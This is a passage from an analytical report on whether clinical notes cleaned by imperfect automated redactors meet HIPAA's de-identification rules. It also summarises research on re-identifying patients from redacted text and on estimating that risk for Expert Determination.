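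Stanford's small model missed about 120 of the 1,031 patient names in Stanford's test notes. It may have removed a few of these under the wrong label. Recall was 0.88 for patients' names and 0.90 for doctors' names, but 0.91 when Posada and colleagues pooled the two into one category. Before releasing such notes, a hospital would still need to know how many of the 120 names remained readable and how many patients they belonged to.

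## Can a redactor that sometimes misses meet HIPAA's Safe Harbor?

A redactor can meet Safe Harbor for any note from which it removes every listed identifier, as long as the hospital doesn't know that the remaining text could identify someone. It is partly open to argument whether a release of thousands of notes qualifies if some still contain a name or a date, because the regulation sets no acceptable miss rate and the official 2012 guidance doesn't discuss one. The stricter answer, that such a release doesn't qualify, has better support.

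### The 18 categories

The eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, gives Safe Harbor's two conditions in full. First, the hospital must remove names, places smaller than a state, dates, phone and fax numbers, email addresses, social security, medical record, health plan, account, certificate and licence numbers, vehicle and device identifiers, web and IP addresses, biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, full-face photographs, and any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. Second, it must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify a patient, alone or combined with other information.

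Safe Harbor allows a text to keep the year of a date, unless the year reveals that someone is over 89. It also allows the first three digits of a ZIP code if the areas sharing them have more than 20,000 people in total.

Safe Harbor's list of identifiers covers patients and their relatives, employers and household members, but not the staff who treat the patients, according to *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) from the Office for Civil Rights (OCR), the part of HHS that enforces HIPAA. Some of the misses in published tests, such as the doctors' names left in three Bordeaux notes, therefore don't break the rule. But a redactor often can't tell a doctor's name from a relative's, so a hospital that wants to keep doctors' names risks keeping some relatives' names too.

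Hospital names are harder to classify. They aren't on Safe Harbor's list of identifiers, but a hospital's name can reveal the town where a patient lives, and Palacios and colleagues argue that the list's last category covers hospital names.

Removing part of an identifier isn't enough. OCR says a data set containing patients' initials, or the last four digits of their social security numbers, would not meet Safe Harbor. A redactor that deletes "Ruth" but leaves "Adeyemi" has failed. Burkin's software also fails if its rule for keeping short numbers leaves the "903" in "MRN ending 903", because those digits are part of a record number.

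### Identifiers in free text

OCR applies the same list of identifiers to database fields and free text. A listed identifier must be removed "if it is recognizable as an identifier". OCR's example of text that is not recognisable as an identifier is an intake note with the words "Newark, NJ" standing alone. The hospital may leave those words in because they might refer to the patient's home, an earlier clinic or the site of a car accident.

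"Recognizable" presumably means recognisable to a careful human reader. If it meant recognisable to the software, a hospital could comply by choosing a bad redactor, which would have less to remove. A careful reader can see that "Ruth Adeyemi" is a name, even if a model gives that a low probability. The exception helps with text that a person would also find ambiguous, such as "5/97", which OCR says could be a date or a ratio.

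In another example, OCR says that the hospital must remove a note's mention that the patient is the Executive Vice President of the state university. OCR also gives "current President of State University" as an example of a unique identifying characteristic, the last category on the list. By the same reasoning, "state poet laureate" is a listed identifier. A redactor with no label for occupations, such as Privacy Filter, can't meet Safe Harbor for Ruth Adeyemi's note without help from another tool or a person.

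The table applies these rules to her note and to two details that it doesn't contain.

| Detail | Under Safe Harbor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| "Ruth Adeyemi", "Tobias", "4471903" | Must go | Regulation |
| "14 March" | Must go | Regulation |
| "State poet laureate" | Must go | OCR's interpretation of the last category |
| Name of the treating doctor | May stay | OCR's guidance |
| "Newark, NJ" without context | May stay | OCR's guidance |
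| "LGH" | Unclear | Arguments on both sides |

### What counts as actual knowledge

OCR defines actual knowledge as "clear and direct knowledge" that the remaining information could identify a patient. A hospital that concludes the text is identifying has this knowledge. OCR also gives examples in which the hospital "must have concluded" this, so a hospital probably can't claim to lack actual knowledge just because it didn't draw an obvious conclusion.

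A hospital has actual knowledge that a patient could be identified if, for example, the patient gave birth to an unusually large number of children at once and the hospital knew that the press had covered the birth. It also has actual knowledge if someone tells it that the recipient has a table or algorithm for identifying the patients. Merely knowing of published re-identification studies doesn't count, because OCR doesn't expect hospitals to assume that every recipient has the researchers' skills, and it says that Safe Harbor was meant to be simple.

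These examples are hard to apply when software processes a million notes that nobody rereads. The press office may know about the multiple birth when the team running the redactor doesn't. The clinician who typed an unusual occupation knew about it too. The regulation refers to the knowledge of "the covered entity" but doesn't explain whose knowledge counts inside a large hospital. A cautious hospital would ask its press office for a list of publicised cases and hold those notes back.

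### Whether HHS has issued anything newer

OCR wrote the guidance after a 2010 workshop, long before hospitals had language models to run on their notes. HHS still has it on its website, and OCR marks it as final in the department's online repository, which carries a disclaimer that its contents generally lack the force of law. The regulation itself makes no exception for ambiguous text, so a hospital that leaves in "Newark, NJ" is relying on the agency's interpretation.

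HHS recently amended the Privacy Rule. The changes appeared on 19 November 2026 and take effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report from GAO, the US Congress's audit office. GAO describes them as promoting patients' involvement and the sharing of records to coordinate care. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) includes a 15-day deadline for giving patients their records among the main changes.

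Those changes don't concern de-identification, but hospitals should still check the amended text. The section that contains Safe Harbor also contains the "minimum necessary" standard, which limits how much PHI a hospital may use or disclose for a given purpose. OCR's director said in April that the office was considering adjustments to that standard, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026).

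### Two readings of "are removed"

On a strict reading, a note that still contains one listed identifier doesn't meet Safe Harbor. A hospital may treat information as de-identified "only if" the identifiers "are removed". The Expert Determination method allows a "very small" risk, but HHS wrote no similar allowance into Safe Harbor. Not knowing about a missed identifier doesn't help either, because the hospital must both remove the identifiers and have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.

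It is less clear whether one missed identifier disqualifies only that note or the whole release. OCR's remark about initials refers to a data set, which might suggest the whole release, but its example could easily be a table with a column of initials, where every record has the same fault. It makes more sense to judge each patient's information separately, since finding Ruth Adeyemi's name in one note doesn't identify the patient in another.

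Even then, a hospital would find it very hard to release a large set of notes without missing an identifier. Suppose it releases 10,000 notes with 7.4 identifiers each, the average in Stanford's test notes, and all of them are on Safe Harbor's list. At a recall of 0.99, about 740 of the 74,000 identifiers would remain. Most notes would have none left, but the hospital couldn't tell which ones without checking them. To have an even chance of removing every identifier, the redactor could miss no more than about 1 in 107,000, assuming misses are independent.

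On a more lenient "process" reading, a hospital meets Safe Harbor if it uses a sound method and knows of no remaining identifiers. Some of OCR's guidance supports this reading. In its example of a patient recorded as a former university president, OCR says the hospital does not meet Safe Harbor unless it made "a sufficient good faith effort" to remove the occupation. OCR also accepts that properly de-identified data carries a risk of identification that is "not zero".

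There is also a practical argument against treating one miss as failure. Human reviewers miss identifiers too, so hardly any large collection of free text could meet that standard, however carefully people checked it. Yet OCR plainly expects hospitals to use Safe Harbor for free text.

These arguments are weak. The remark about good faith comes from OCR's discussion of actual knowledge, and the hospital in that example has already removed the listed identifiers. The remark about residual risk concerns properly applied methods, and a hospital that leaves in a patient's name hasn't applied the method properly. The practical argument is the strongest, but it is a reason to change the rule or to use Expert Determination, which allows for some risk.

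The strict reading therefore seems right about the text's legal status. A careful process may still affect how OCR treats a hospital after a mistake, but that is separate from whether the note was de-identified.

### What a hospital knows after an audit

Suppose people check 500 of the 10,000 notes and find 37 identifiers that the redactor missed, which is 1% of the identifiers in those notes. The hospital can remove these 37. It can also expect about 700 more in the 9,500 unchecked notes, but it doesn't know where they are.

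The hospital could argue that this isn't actual knowledge. OCR requires the knowledge to be clear and direct, and an error rate doesn't identify any particular patient. The hospital could also argue that if knowing about re-identification studies doesn't count, knowing an error rate shouldn't either.

The comparison is weak because a published study concerns what someone might do with another data set, while the audit measured this one. OCR describes actual knowledge as awareness that the information "is not actually de-identified information", and a hospital that expects 700 more identifiers fits that description. The regulation's test is whether the information could identify "an individual", which doesn't seem to require knowing which one.

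What the hospital knows depends on the kind of identifiers the audit found. If all 37 were visit dates, the hospital knows that listed identifiers remain, so the release fails the first condition, but the hospital doesn't necessarily know that anyone could identify a patient from those dates. If 4 of the 37 were patients' full names, it can expect about 76 more names in the unchecked notes, and it could hardly deny knowing that the release identifies people.

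All of this is interpretation, because neither the regulation nor OCR's guidance covers how to treat a measured error rate. On the strict reading, the question matters less because the missed identifiers already break Safe Harbor's first condition. On the process reading, a hospital needs an audit to show that its method is sound, but the audit also gives it knowledge of leaks. A hospital that never checked would be in a stronger position, and this bad incentive is another reason to doubt the process reading.

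The hospital can avoid part of the problem by auditing the redacted text before releasing any of it. It can then correct any misses the audit finds before anyone outside sees the identifiers.

### When someone finds a leak after release

A note that fails Safe Harbor, and that no expert has certified, is still PHI. If the hospital sent it to someone who had no right to receive PHI, it made a disclosure that the Privacy Rule doesn't permit. Under the definition of a breach in the eCFR, the law presumes that such a disclosure is a breach unless the hospital demonstrates a low probability that the information "has been compromised". The hospital has to base this on a risk assessment that considers at least four factors:

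- what the information was, including the types of identifiers and the likelihood of re-identification
- who received it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the hospital has reduced the risk since.

The probability of identification therefore affects whether the hospital has to notify anyone, even though a low probability doesn't excuse a missed identifier under Safe Harbor. The hospital could probably show that the risk was low if it left "14 March" in a note and sent it to three researchers who had signed a confidentiality agreement. It almost certainly couldn't show this if Ruth Adeyemi's name remained next to her suspected stroke in a file on a public website.

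If the hospital can't show a low probability of compromise, it has to notify the patients affected. D3Rx's *Four-Factor Breach Risk Assessment*, a compliance summary, states that the 60-day notification period starts at discovery, not at the end of the investigation. It also states that the hospital must document every assessment, including those that lead to no notification, and keep the records for at least six years. Even harmless leaks therefore create work, and a release with hundreds of leftover dates could create a lot of it.

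The law also treats a breach as discovered on the day the hospital would have known about it with reasonable diligence, if that is earlier than the day it actually knew. This includes what any member of the workforce knew or would have known, according to Accountable's *HIPAA Omnibus Final Rule Breach Notification*. Avoiding an audit might help a hospital argue that it had no actual knowledge under Safe Harbor, but it wouldn't necessarily delay the start of the 60 days. It is uncertain whether an audit that finds 37 leaks and predicts 700 more counts as discovering all of them, but it at least gives the hospital a strong reason to search the other notes.

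There seems to be no published enforcement case over an identifier that an automated redactor missed. According to Morgan Lewis, the priorities OCR's director announced in April 2026 were security risk analysis and management, patients' access to their records, and the confidentiality of substance-use treatment. A hospital may conclude that OCR is unlikely to investigate a few leftover dates, but the lack of cases doesn't show that OCR accepts the process reading.

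### Limited data sets

HIPAA also lets hospitals share a limited data set, which keeps more detail than Safe Harbor allows. The hospital must exclude 16 kinds of direct identifier, including names, record numbers and phone numbers, but it may keep full dates, towns and ZIP codes. The list of exclusions has no final category for other unique characteristics. The list therefore doesn't require the hospital to remove "14 March" or "state poet laureate".

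In exchange, the text remains PHI, and the hospital may share it only for research, public health or health care operations. The recipient must sign a data use agreement promising not to identify or contact the patients, to use appropriate safeguards, and to report any use or disclosure that the agreement doesn't allow.

Most of what Morpheus missed in its Greek test notes was dates of care and hospital details, which the rules for a limited data set would generally allow.

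A limited data set is PHI that "excludes" the direct identifiers, and the regulation sets no tolerance for missing some of those either. Relatives' identifiers must also be removed, including a relative's name such as "Tobias". Stanford's small model missed 12% of patients' names, so its unchecked output would not reliably qualify as a limited data set.

A miss should usually have milder consequences, though. The recipient has already promised not to identify anyone, and that should count in the hospital's favour when it assesses the risk. This is probably a better option than Safe Harbor for a hospital whose researchers need dates, even if its redactor is very good.

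### Surrogates and shifted dates

Safe Harbor lets a hospital replace a real name with a fake one. If the software replaces "Ruth Adeyemi" with a randomly chosen name, such as "Helen Marsh", the new name carries no information about her. It's less clear that Safe Harbor allows a fake name computed from the real one.

*TIDE 2.0* makes its surrogates this way, with a secret key, and researchers can use them like codes to follow one patient across many notes. The regulation prohibits codes derived from information about the patient, and this rule may therefore apply to the surrogates. The regulation also requires that nobody could translate a code to identify the patient, and that the hospital doesn't disclose the method for reversing it.

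OCR says that hospitals using Safe Harbor must generally remove codes derived from PHI, such as a code made by scrambling a value without a secret key. A recipient could scramble a list of likely names in the same way and look for matches. A secret key would prevent this, but OCR expressly permits codes made with one only under Expert Determination, and only if the hospital keeps the key secret.

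The surrogates in *TIDE 2.0* probably need an expert's approval, because someone with the key could test whether a surrogate matched a particular patient. That person couldn't always work backwards from a surrogate to one name, since many real names share each entry in the list, but few full names shared a surrogate in the Stanford test.

Its treatment of record numbers fits Safe Harbor even less well. The regulation rules out replacement numbers that are derived from information about the patient or can be translated back. An encrypted record number is derived from the original, and anyone with the key can decrypt it.

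The law firm Morgan Lewis similarly says that masking, or replacing identifiers with fictional values or tokens, isn't de-identification by itself because someone with the key can reverse it. It says masking may still support an expert's determination.

A hospital that wants both Safe Harbor and consistent surrogates could assign the surrogates at random and keep a table of whom each one stands for. The surrogates then wouldn't be derived from patients' names, but the hospital would have to protect the table closely, because anyone who stole it could reverse them.

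Shifted dates raise a similar question, because Safe Harbor requires the hospital to remove every element of a date except the year. If the software moves Ruth Adeyemi's visit from 14 March to 24 March, the new date is still derived from the real one, even though the hospital could say that the real day and month are gone. OCR doesn't allow parts or derivatives of listed identifiers. It describes replacing a value with a nearby one, such as a patient's age with another within two years of it, but lists this among the methods available to an expert.

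The regulation doesn't mention date shifting, so it's unsettled whether shifted dates meet Safe Harbor, and it's more cautious to assume they don't. A hospital that relies on Safe Harbor can keep the year and probably also the length of a stay in days, since "stayed 14 days" contains no part of a date. If researchers need the order and spacing of every event, the hospital can share real dates in a limited data set or ask an expert to assess the shifted dates.

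## Can patients be identified from text after redaction?

Patients can sometimes be identified from redacted text, but this depends heavily on what the reader already knows. The reader may recognise an identifier that the redactor missed, such as the name "Adeyemi", or may work out who the patient is from the story itself, even when every listed identifier has been removed.

Replacing identifiers with surrogates (realistic fake values) protects patients only by making missed identifiers harder to recognize. In experiments, surrogates hid most missed identifiers from human readers but only about a third from an attacker who trained a model to find them. Attacks that instead identify patients from the events described in the text have mostly relied on a list of patients or other detailed records that outsiders rarely have.

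### Finding real names among fake ones

In one experiment, a typical trained redactor processed 200 notes from two healthcare settings, and software replaced everything it caught with surrogates. Four readers, two from the institution the notes came from and two outsiders, then tried to pick out the real identifiers the redactor had missed. On average they found 27% of them, and only about 37% of what they flagged was real.

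Suppose a hospital releases a thousand notes with 74 missed identifiers, as in the earlier example based on Stanford's notes. At those rates, a reader would flag about 54 suspected leaks, of which 20 would be real. The reader wouldn't know which 20, but could check some of the 54 against other sources.

*The machine giveth and the machine taketh away* (Carrell, Cronkite and colleagues, 2019) tested a stronger method, the parrot attack, on 800 outpatient notes from a health system in Washington State. The attacker marks everything that looks like an identifier, real or fake, in some of the released notes and trains a model on those marks. Nearly all the marked items are surrogates for identifiers that the original redactor caught, so the new model learns to find the same kinds of text and tends to miss the same kinds. The attacker then runs the model on the remaining notes and looks for names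 and dates it failed to mark, because the original redactor probably missed those as well.

This exposed about two-thirds of the leaks. The attacker needed no outside information about the patients and only had to mark up some of the released notes. A language model could probably do much of that marking now.

These results conflict with Ford and colleagues' argument, based on two studies, that spotting a leak among surrogates is nearly impossible. They estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities that the redactor misses an identifier, that an attacker recognises it, and that the attacker gets access to the text. They put the second probability close to zero. If it is 27% or 67% instead, the safety of the text depends much more on who can get access to it. *Use of "Hidden in Plain Sight" de-identification methodology in electronic healthcare data* (Farrow, Wilde and colleagues, 2022)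 also reports minimal risk from surrogates, but for Scottish data held in a safe haven, where access is controlled.

*The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* says that with surrogates, "it will not be apparent which names are original". This claim is too strong, given the parrot attack. Stanford's surrogates also matched the gender of the original name but not its ethnicity. Zambare and colleagues found that some redactors miss far more identifiers typical of Bengali or Spanish speakers than American ones. A missed Bengali name may stand out among mostly American surrogates, so surrogates could give the least protection to the patients whose names are most likely to be missed.

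How software assigns surrogates also affects whether patients can be identified. If a note mentions Ruth Adeyemi ten times and the redactor misses one, software that always uses the same surrogate produces nine mentions of Helen Marsh and one of Ruth Adeyemi, and a reader can easily guess that they are the same person. Choosing a new name at random for each mention hides the real one better, but the note no longer shows that all ten mentions refer to one person.

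*A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (Osborne, Trotter and colleagues, 2025) tested both strategies and a third in which each surrogate depends on the one before. The third consistently did better than always using the same surrogate for a name, both on simulated data and on notes from two institutions. *TIDE 2.0* always uses the same surrogate, so it gives up some protection.

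### Matching hospital records to the news

Surrogates do not protect a patient who can be identified by matching the record to a newspaper story. *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data* (Sweeney, 2013) used a file of all 648,384 hospital stays in the state in 2011. The file, which anyone could buy for $50, contained no names but gave each patient's sex, ZIP code, age in months, hospital, diagnoses and month of discharge.

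Sweeney searched local newspapers for reports of people in hospital and found 81 who could be in the file. Most were victims of road accidents or assaults. A public records service supplied their ZIP codes and dates of birth. A computer then searched for hospital records that matched everything known about each person, ignoring one or two details if none did.

Of the 81 people, 35 matched exactly one record, 21 matched two or more, and 25 matched none. A reporter reached eight of the 35, and all eight confirmed that the record was theirs. Ten of the 35 records contained potentially sensitive details, such as drug dependency or venereal disease. Sweeney then gave five harder cases to a temporary office worker with no technical training, who found the right record for all five in two working days.

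State collections like this one are exempt from HIPAA, and the file was more detailed than Safe Harbor allows. Safe Harbor would have removed the month of discharge, the month of birth and the last two digits of the ZIP code, all of which helped with the matching.

The 43% success rate also applies only to people the attacker already knew a good deal about. The 35 matches are about 1 in 18,500 of the hospital stays in the file. The first figure is useful to a patient worried about a nosy employer who knows when they were off sick, and the second to a hospital worried about someone trying to identify everyone in a release.

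Notes can contain more indirectly identifying details than a table. Ford and colleagues give the example of a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift. A redactor that looks for names, dates and numbers would not remove the mention of the lift. Ford and colleagues also describe a study of a year's discharge summaries from three Edinburgh hospitals, which found that patients are easier to identify when several of their records are available. Palacios and colleagues cite research showing that even the set of facilities a patient visits can single them out.

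### The 37-fold figure

The claim that redacted notes carry a 37-fold higher risk of re-identification comes from *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The figure compares two ways of guessing which patient a redacted note is about. It doesn't compare redacted notes with unredacted ones, or today's risk with the risk before language models.

The study used 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, after Philter had cleaned them. Jiang and colleagues trained BERT to predict six facts from a redacted note: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and whether they lived in a richer or poorer area, plus the year and month of the note. A simulated attacker looked up the predicted combination in a database of patients and picked one of the matches at random. The probability of picking the right patient is:

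(probability that the matching group includes the patient) × (1 ÷ number of patients in the group)

The attacker could also accept several values for a fact, such as the three most likely boroughs, which makes the group more likely to include the patient but also larger. Jiang and colleagues tried every setting, and the best one gave a probability of 0.34%. They also simulated an attacker who ignores the note, guesses the most common value for each fact, and then picks at random. The best probability for that attacker was 0.0091%, about one thirty-seventh as high.

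The attacker with the language model would still name the wrong patient about 293 times out of 294, and could not tell which guess was right. Some of the advantage over the other attacker comes from facts that Safe Harbor allows to stay in a note. The model predicted sex with over 99.7% accuracy, and knowing the sex roughly halves the number of candidates, which doubles the attacker's chances. The year may also stay, and if notes were spread evenly over the study's ten years, knowing it would multiply the chances by ten. An attacker without any model could do about 20 times better than chance if the note stated both facts.

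Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34% risk to the 278 million Americans living in cities and conclude that accepting it would expose more than 800,000 people. This doesn't follow, because a longer list of patients puts more people in every matching group and lowers the chance of picking the right one. The estimate would hold only if, for each person, the attacker had a list about as short as the one in the test.

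The study describes 0.34% as a lower bound, since a real attacker wouldn't have to pick at random and could use social media to narrow the group. But the attacker in the study had the big advantage of a complete patient database and a training set of redacted notes with the right answers. Training on a thousand of these notes was enough for the model to beat random guessing on every fact.

A second experiment tested how well a model could predict a patient's borough. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the model scored 59 from the diagnosis alone, 78 from redacted notes and 83 from unredacted notes. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of the re-identification risk comes from text that redactors leave in place.

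Predicting a patient's borough is very different from identifying the patient, so that conclusion goes too far. A note that still contains "Ruth Adeyemi" identifies her, even if her name reveals little about where she lives. Some of the signal in the redacted notes may also come from identifiers that Philter missed. But the score for diagnosis alone suggests that no redactor could remove every clue about a patient's background and still leave a useful medical note.

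### What the attacker already has

Another test used notes from Weill Cornell Medicine, also in New York. Researchers ran the notes through three redactors and had a large language model try to match each redacted note to its patient. Even with the best redactor, the model re-identified 9% of the notes. This is far more than 0.34%, but the attackers had different information, so the two figures don't show which attack is better.

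In both tests, the attacker had to match a note to a patient already on file. A hospital employee or an insurer could realistically do this, but a stranger who finds the notes online has no such file. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes a test in which a simulated attacker ranks the patients in a database. For each note, the hospital gets a shortlist that contains the right patient with a chosen level of confidence. A shortlist of three is alarming if the attacker has the same database, but someone without it would first have to find out who the candidates were. A stranger can still identify some patients, such as a state poet laureate, from public sources.

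In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) measured how much the attacker's knowledge affects re-identification. They used 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which people had marked the identifiers to hide. For each gap in a judgment, a search program found related passages in a collection of background documents, and a four-billion-parameter language model used them to guess the missing text. The model filled the gaps in several orders, and the attack kept the guesses with the highest combined probability.

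The attacker had either general background documents, such as case summaries and legal reports, or the original judgments. The table shows the share of hidden identifiers that the model recovered exactly, with and without training to reason before answering.

| Background documents | Model | Direct identifiers | Quasi-identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Ordinary | 6.9% | 15.2% |
| General | Reasoning | 6.6% | 16.2% |
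| Original judgments | Ordinary | 76.9% | 46.3% |
| Original judgments | Reasoning | 81.5% | 55.2% |

Access to the original documents made far more difference than using a reasoning model. Someone with the originals already knows the names, so the 81.5% figure mainly measures how easily an insider could link a redacted document to its source.

Even the general collection favoured the attacker, because it included made-up articles and blog posts summarising the cases under attack. Few clinic visits get that kind of coverage. But Charpentier and Lison tested only a small language model, and a stronger one might recover more from the same documents.

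### Few recorded attacks

Ford and colleagues cite a review that found only six published re-identification attacks on health data, none of them on clinical text. Most of the re-identified data had not been prepared to a recognised standard such as HIPAA's. The one attack on health data that did meet a standard had a success rate of 0.013%, or about 1 in 7,700. Ford and colleagues also know of no patient harmed through MIMIC-III, a version of the MIMIC records that has been almost publicly available for years.

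A US study of breaches between 2019 and 2021, in which more than 90 million health records leaked or were stolen, found no case of re-identification or harm. This is weak evidence about redacted notes, because most of those records came from hospitals' own servers or from emails, and ordinary records usually include patients' names.

The lack of known cases is some reassurance, but people who identify patients for gain have no reason to publish their results. Patients may not find out that they have been identified. Sweeney points out that most people don't know the state databases exist, and that it's unclear where to report a violation. Most published attacks are demonstrations by researchers, so they can't show how often people try to identify patients outside research.

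Ford and colleagues conclude that the risk of identification is very low when researchers work on redacted notes inside a secure environment. Such an environment can stop users from bringing in another data set, which prevents most of the matching described above, although a researcher could still recognise a neighbour from the details in a note.

### Making text harder to search for

Even after identifiers are removed, someone can link a redacted note to its original by searching for a phrase that appears in both. An ex-husband who kept a discharge letter could search the released notes for a sentence from it, then read whatever else the release contains about the same patient. Long phrases work well for this because they are rarely repeated. In 13,759 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, 93% of the distinct eight-word phrases appeared in only one document.

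In *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, Lison and Anderson (2025) built an index of these phrases and used it to find the ones in each redacted document that pointed to a single original. A four-billion-parameter language model then reworded those phrases, repeating until none remained or it could find no suitable wording. The table shows the share of revealing phrases left in the court judgments under four methods. The last column also counts phrases that reveal the source only when combined.

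| Method | Single phrases | Combinations of up to three |
|---|---|---|
| Language model rewrites the whole text | 60% | 70% |
| Software swaps in synonyms | 35% | 62% |
| Language model rewords listed single phrases | 0.1% | 43% |
| Language model rewords listed phrases and combinations | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Simply asking a language model to rewrite a note is a poor defence because it leaves most of the revealing phrases intact. The most thorough method took 53 seconds per document on one graphics card, so a million documents of similar length would take about 20 months.

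Rewriting the text also doesn't stop an attacker who compares documents by meaning instead of wording. When Lison and Anderson tested this attack, the original usually remained the closest match even after many rounds of rewriting. They had to delete about half the words in a judgment, leaving it barely readable, before the program stopped finding its source. They consider this attack less of a concern than a phrase search because it requires the full originals, while a phrase search can work with a few remembered words.

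The method hasn't been tested on clinical notes, where it could be harder to apply. It changed the meaning of Wikipedia biographies more than the meaning of court judgments, because many of the rare phrases in biographies were names and specialised terms. The rare phrases in a medical note may well include the diagnosis. Rewording also brings back the risk of turning "stroke not ruled out" into its opposite.

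*Anonpsy* (2026) goes further and changes the story itself, using a graph-based method to rewrite psychiatric case histories while preserving their structure. Psychiatrists rated the risk of identification from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant that a knowledgeable insider could plausibly recognise the patient. Across 50 ratings, the average was 1.54 for this method and 2.80 for ordinary rewriting by a language model. These ratings are opinions about risk rather than results of an attempt to identify patients. A history altered this much might still be useful for teaching, but a researcher who needs to know what happened to the patient would need the original.

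## How could an expert certify text cleaned by a redactor that makes mistakes?

An expert could certify the text by showing that its intended recipients would be very unlikely to identify anyone from it, even using the identifiers that the redactor missed. HIPAA calls this method Expert Determination. Certification is much easier to justify for a controlled research environment than for a public website, but in both cases it depends on some numbers that are largely guesses.

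### What the regulation asks of the expert

The eCFR text requires an expert with knowledge and experience of "generally accepted statistical and scientific principles" for making information unidentifiable. The expert must determine that there is a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the information, alone or with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the methods and results that justify this conclusion.

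No degree or licence makes someone an expert. If OCR investigated, it would review the person's training and professional experience, including experience with de-identifying health information. OCR doesn't prescribe a process, but the hospital must be able to show OCR the documented methods and results on request.

OCR doesn't give a number for "very small" either. A risk that is acceptable in one setting may be too high for the same data in another, so the expert sets the limit based on what the anticipated recipient can do. The usefulness of the data doesn't affect whether it meets the standard.

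HHS suggests judging each detail by whether it stays true of the patient, whether outsiders can find it next to a name, and how few people share it. In Ruth Adeyemi's note, "left grip 4/5" carries little risk, because her grip will change and no public source records it. "State poet laureate" is risky on all three counts. The price of a source also matters. When HHS wrote the guidance, voter lists were free in North Carolina but cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so HHS reasoned that the same data could be riskier in North Carolina.

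### Why a known miss rate can fit

Expert Determination doesn't list identifiers that the hospital must remove. If an expert knows that a redactor leaves a name in 2% of letters, the expert can include those letters in the risk estimate.

HHS says that satisfying either method demonstrates that the hospital has met the Privacy Rule's general standard. That standard covers only information that "does not identify an individual", so a sceptic could object that a letter containing "Ruth Adeyemi" plainly fails it. But before anyone checks the letters, the expert can only say that each has about a 2% chance of containing a name. Once someone finds Ruth Adeyemi's name, her letter is no longer uncertain, and the hospital should remove the name whatever the certificate says.

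An average can also hide patients at higher risk. OCR expects experts to look for the record most vulnerable to identification, but accepts that they may not know which one it is and may have to measure risk in several ways. With redacted text, nobody knows exactly which letters still contain a name, but an expert can often tell which patients are more likely to be affected. If the redactor misses Bengali names far more often than American ones, the expert should calculate the risk for patients with Bengali names separately.

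### From a missed identifier to an identified patient

A missed identifier harms nobody unless someone notices it and connects it to a person. The basic calculation is therefore a product:

risk = (chance that someone tries) × (chance that an identifier remains) × (chance that they recognise it as real) × (chance that it leads to a person)

Scaiano and colleagues developed a version for text. For direct identifiers, the risk for a document is:

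*A* × [1 − (1 − *hw*₁(1 − *r*₁)) × (1 − *hw*₂(1 − *r*₂)) × …]

This formula adds two terms to the earlier one for leaked direct identifiers. *A* is the chance that someone attempts to identify a patient, and *h* is the chance that they recognise a missed identifier among the surrogates. The formula has no term for whether the identifier leads to a person, because Scaiano and colleagues cautiously assume that it always does.

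They set *h* at 0.1, based on early experiments with human readers. That now looks too low, since readers in another experiment found 27% of missed identifiers and the parrot attack found about two-thirds. If the hospital uses placeholders instead of surrogates, *h* should be 1, because nothing disguises a missed name.

A low *h* can also make a poor redactor look safe. If every document contains a name and the redactor fully removes it from only 40% of them, the formula gives a risk of 0.06 even though 60% of documents leak. Scaiano and colleagues therefore do not count surrogates as reducing risk when recall for a direct identifier falls below 0.9. For quasi-identifiers, they chose a cut-off of 0.7, based on their judgement and what the institution releasing the data would accept.

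The value of *h* matters even more for quasi-identifiers, because the attacker has to recognise at least two of them. In the earlier example of a document with five quasi-identifiers that each appear twice, the chance of leaking two or more was about 8%. The chance that the attacker recognises at least two is 0.09% if *h* is 0.1 and 3.7% if *h* is 0.67.

Scaiano and colleagues tried the method on 120 documents from the University of Michigan. The redactor missed 2.4% of direct identifiers and 12.4% of quasi-identifiers, but the estimated risks of identification were only 0.74% and 0.22%. The estimates are lower than the miss rates because the method counts surrogates and controls on the recipient as reducing the risk. That makes it more realistic than recall alone, but only if those reductions are justified.

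### A worked example

Suppose a hospital wants to release 10,000 letters, each about a different patient, with surrogates in place of the identifiers its redactor caught. The recognition rates below come from the experiments with human readers and the parrot attack, and the other figures are invented.

| Assumption | Research environment | Public website |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tries to identify patients | 5% | 100% |
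| A letter still contains a direct identifier | 4% | 4% |
| The attacker recognises it as real | 27% | 67% |
| It leads to one person | 50% | 50% |
| Patients identified through missed identifiers, on average | 2.7 | 134 |

The 50% allows for leaks such as "James", which fits too many people to identify anyone.

The expert also has to add the risk from the story that remains after redaction. Suppose one patient in a thousand has a story that an attacker could match to a person, such as a poet laureate's. This adds 10 patients on the public website and 0.5 in the research environment, bringing the totals to 144 and 3.2. The example leaves out missed dates and towns, so the real totals would be somewhat higher.

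The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Research environment | Public website |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 144 |
| Redactor leaks in 2% of letters instead of 4% | 1.9 | 77 |
| Attacker recognises 10% of leaks | 1.5 | 30 |
| Placeholders replace surrogates, so attacker recognises every leak | 10.5 | 210 |
| Every recognised leak leads to a person | 5.9 | 278 |
| One patient in 100 has an identifying story | 7.7 | 234 |
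| Someone certainly tries | 64 | 144 |

For the research environment, the result depends mostly on the chance that someone tries to identify patients. The average of 3.2 patients combines a 5% chance that an attacker identifies about 64 patients with a 95% chance that nobody tries. For the public website, the recognition rate matters most. Using Scaiano and colleagues' value of 0.1 would cut the total by about four-fifths, and the stories would then account for a third of the reduced total.

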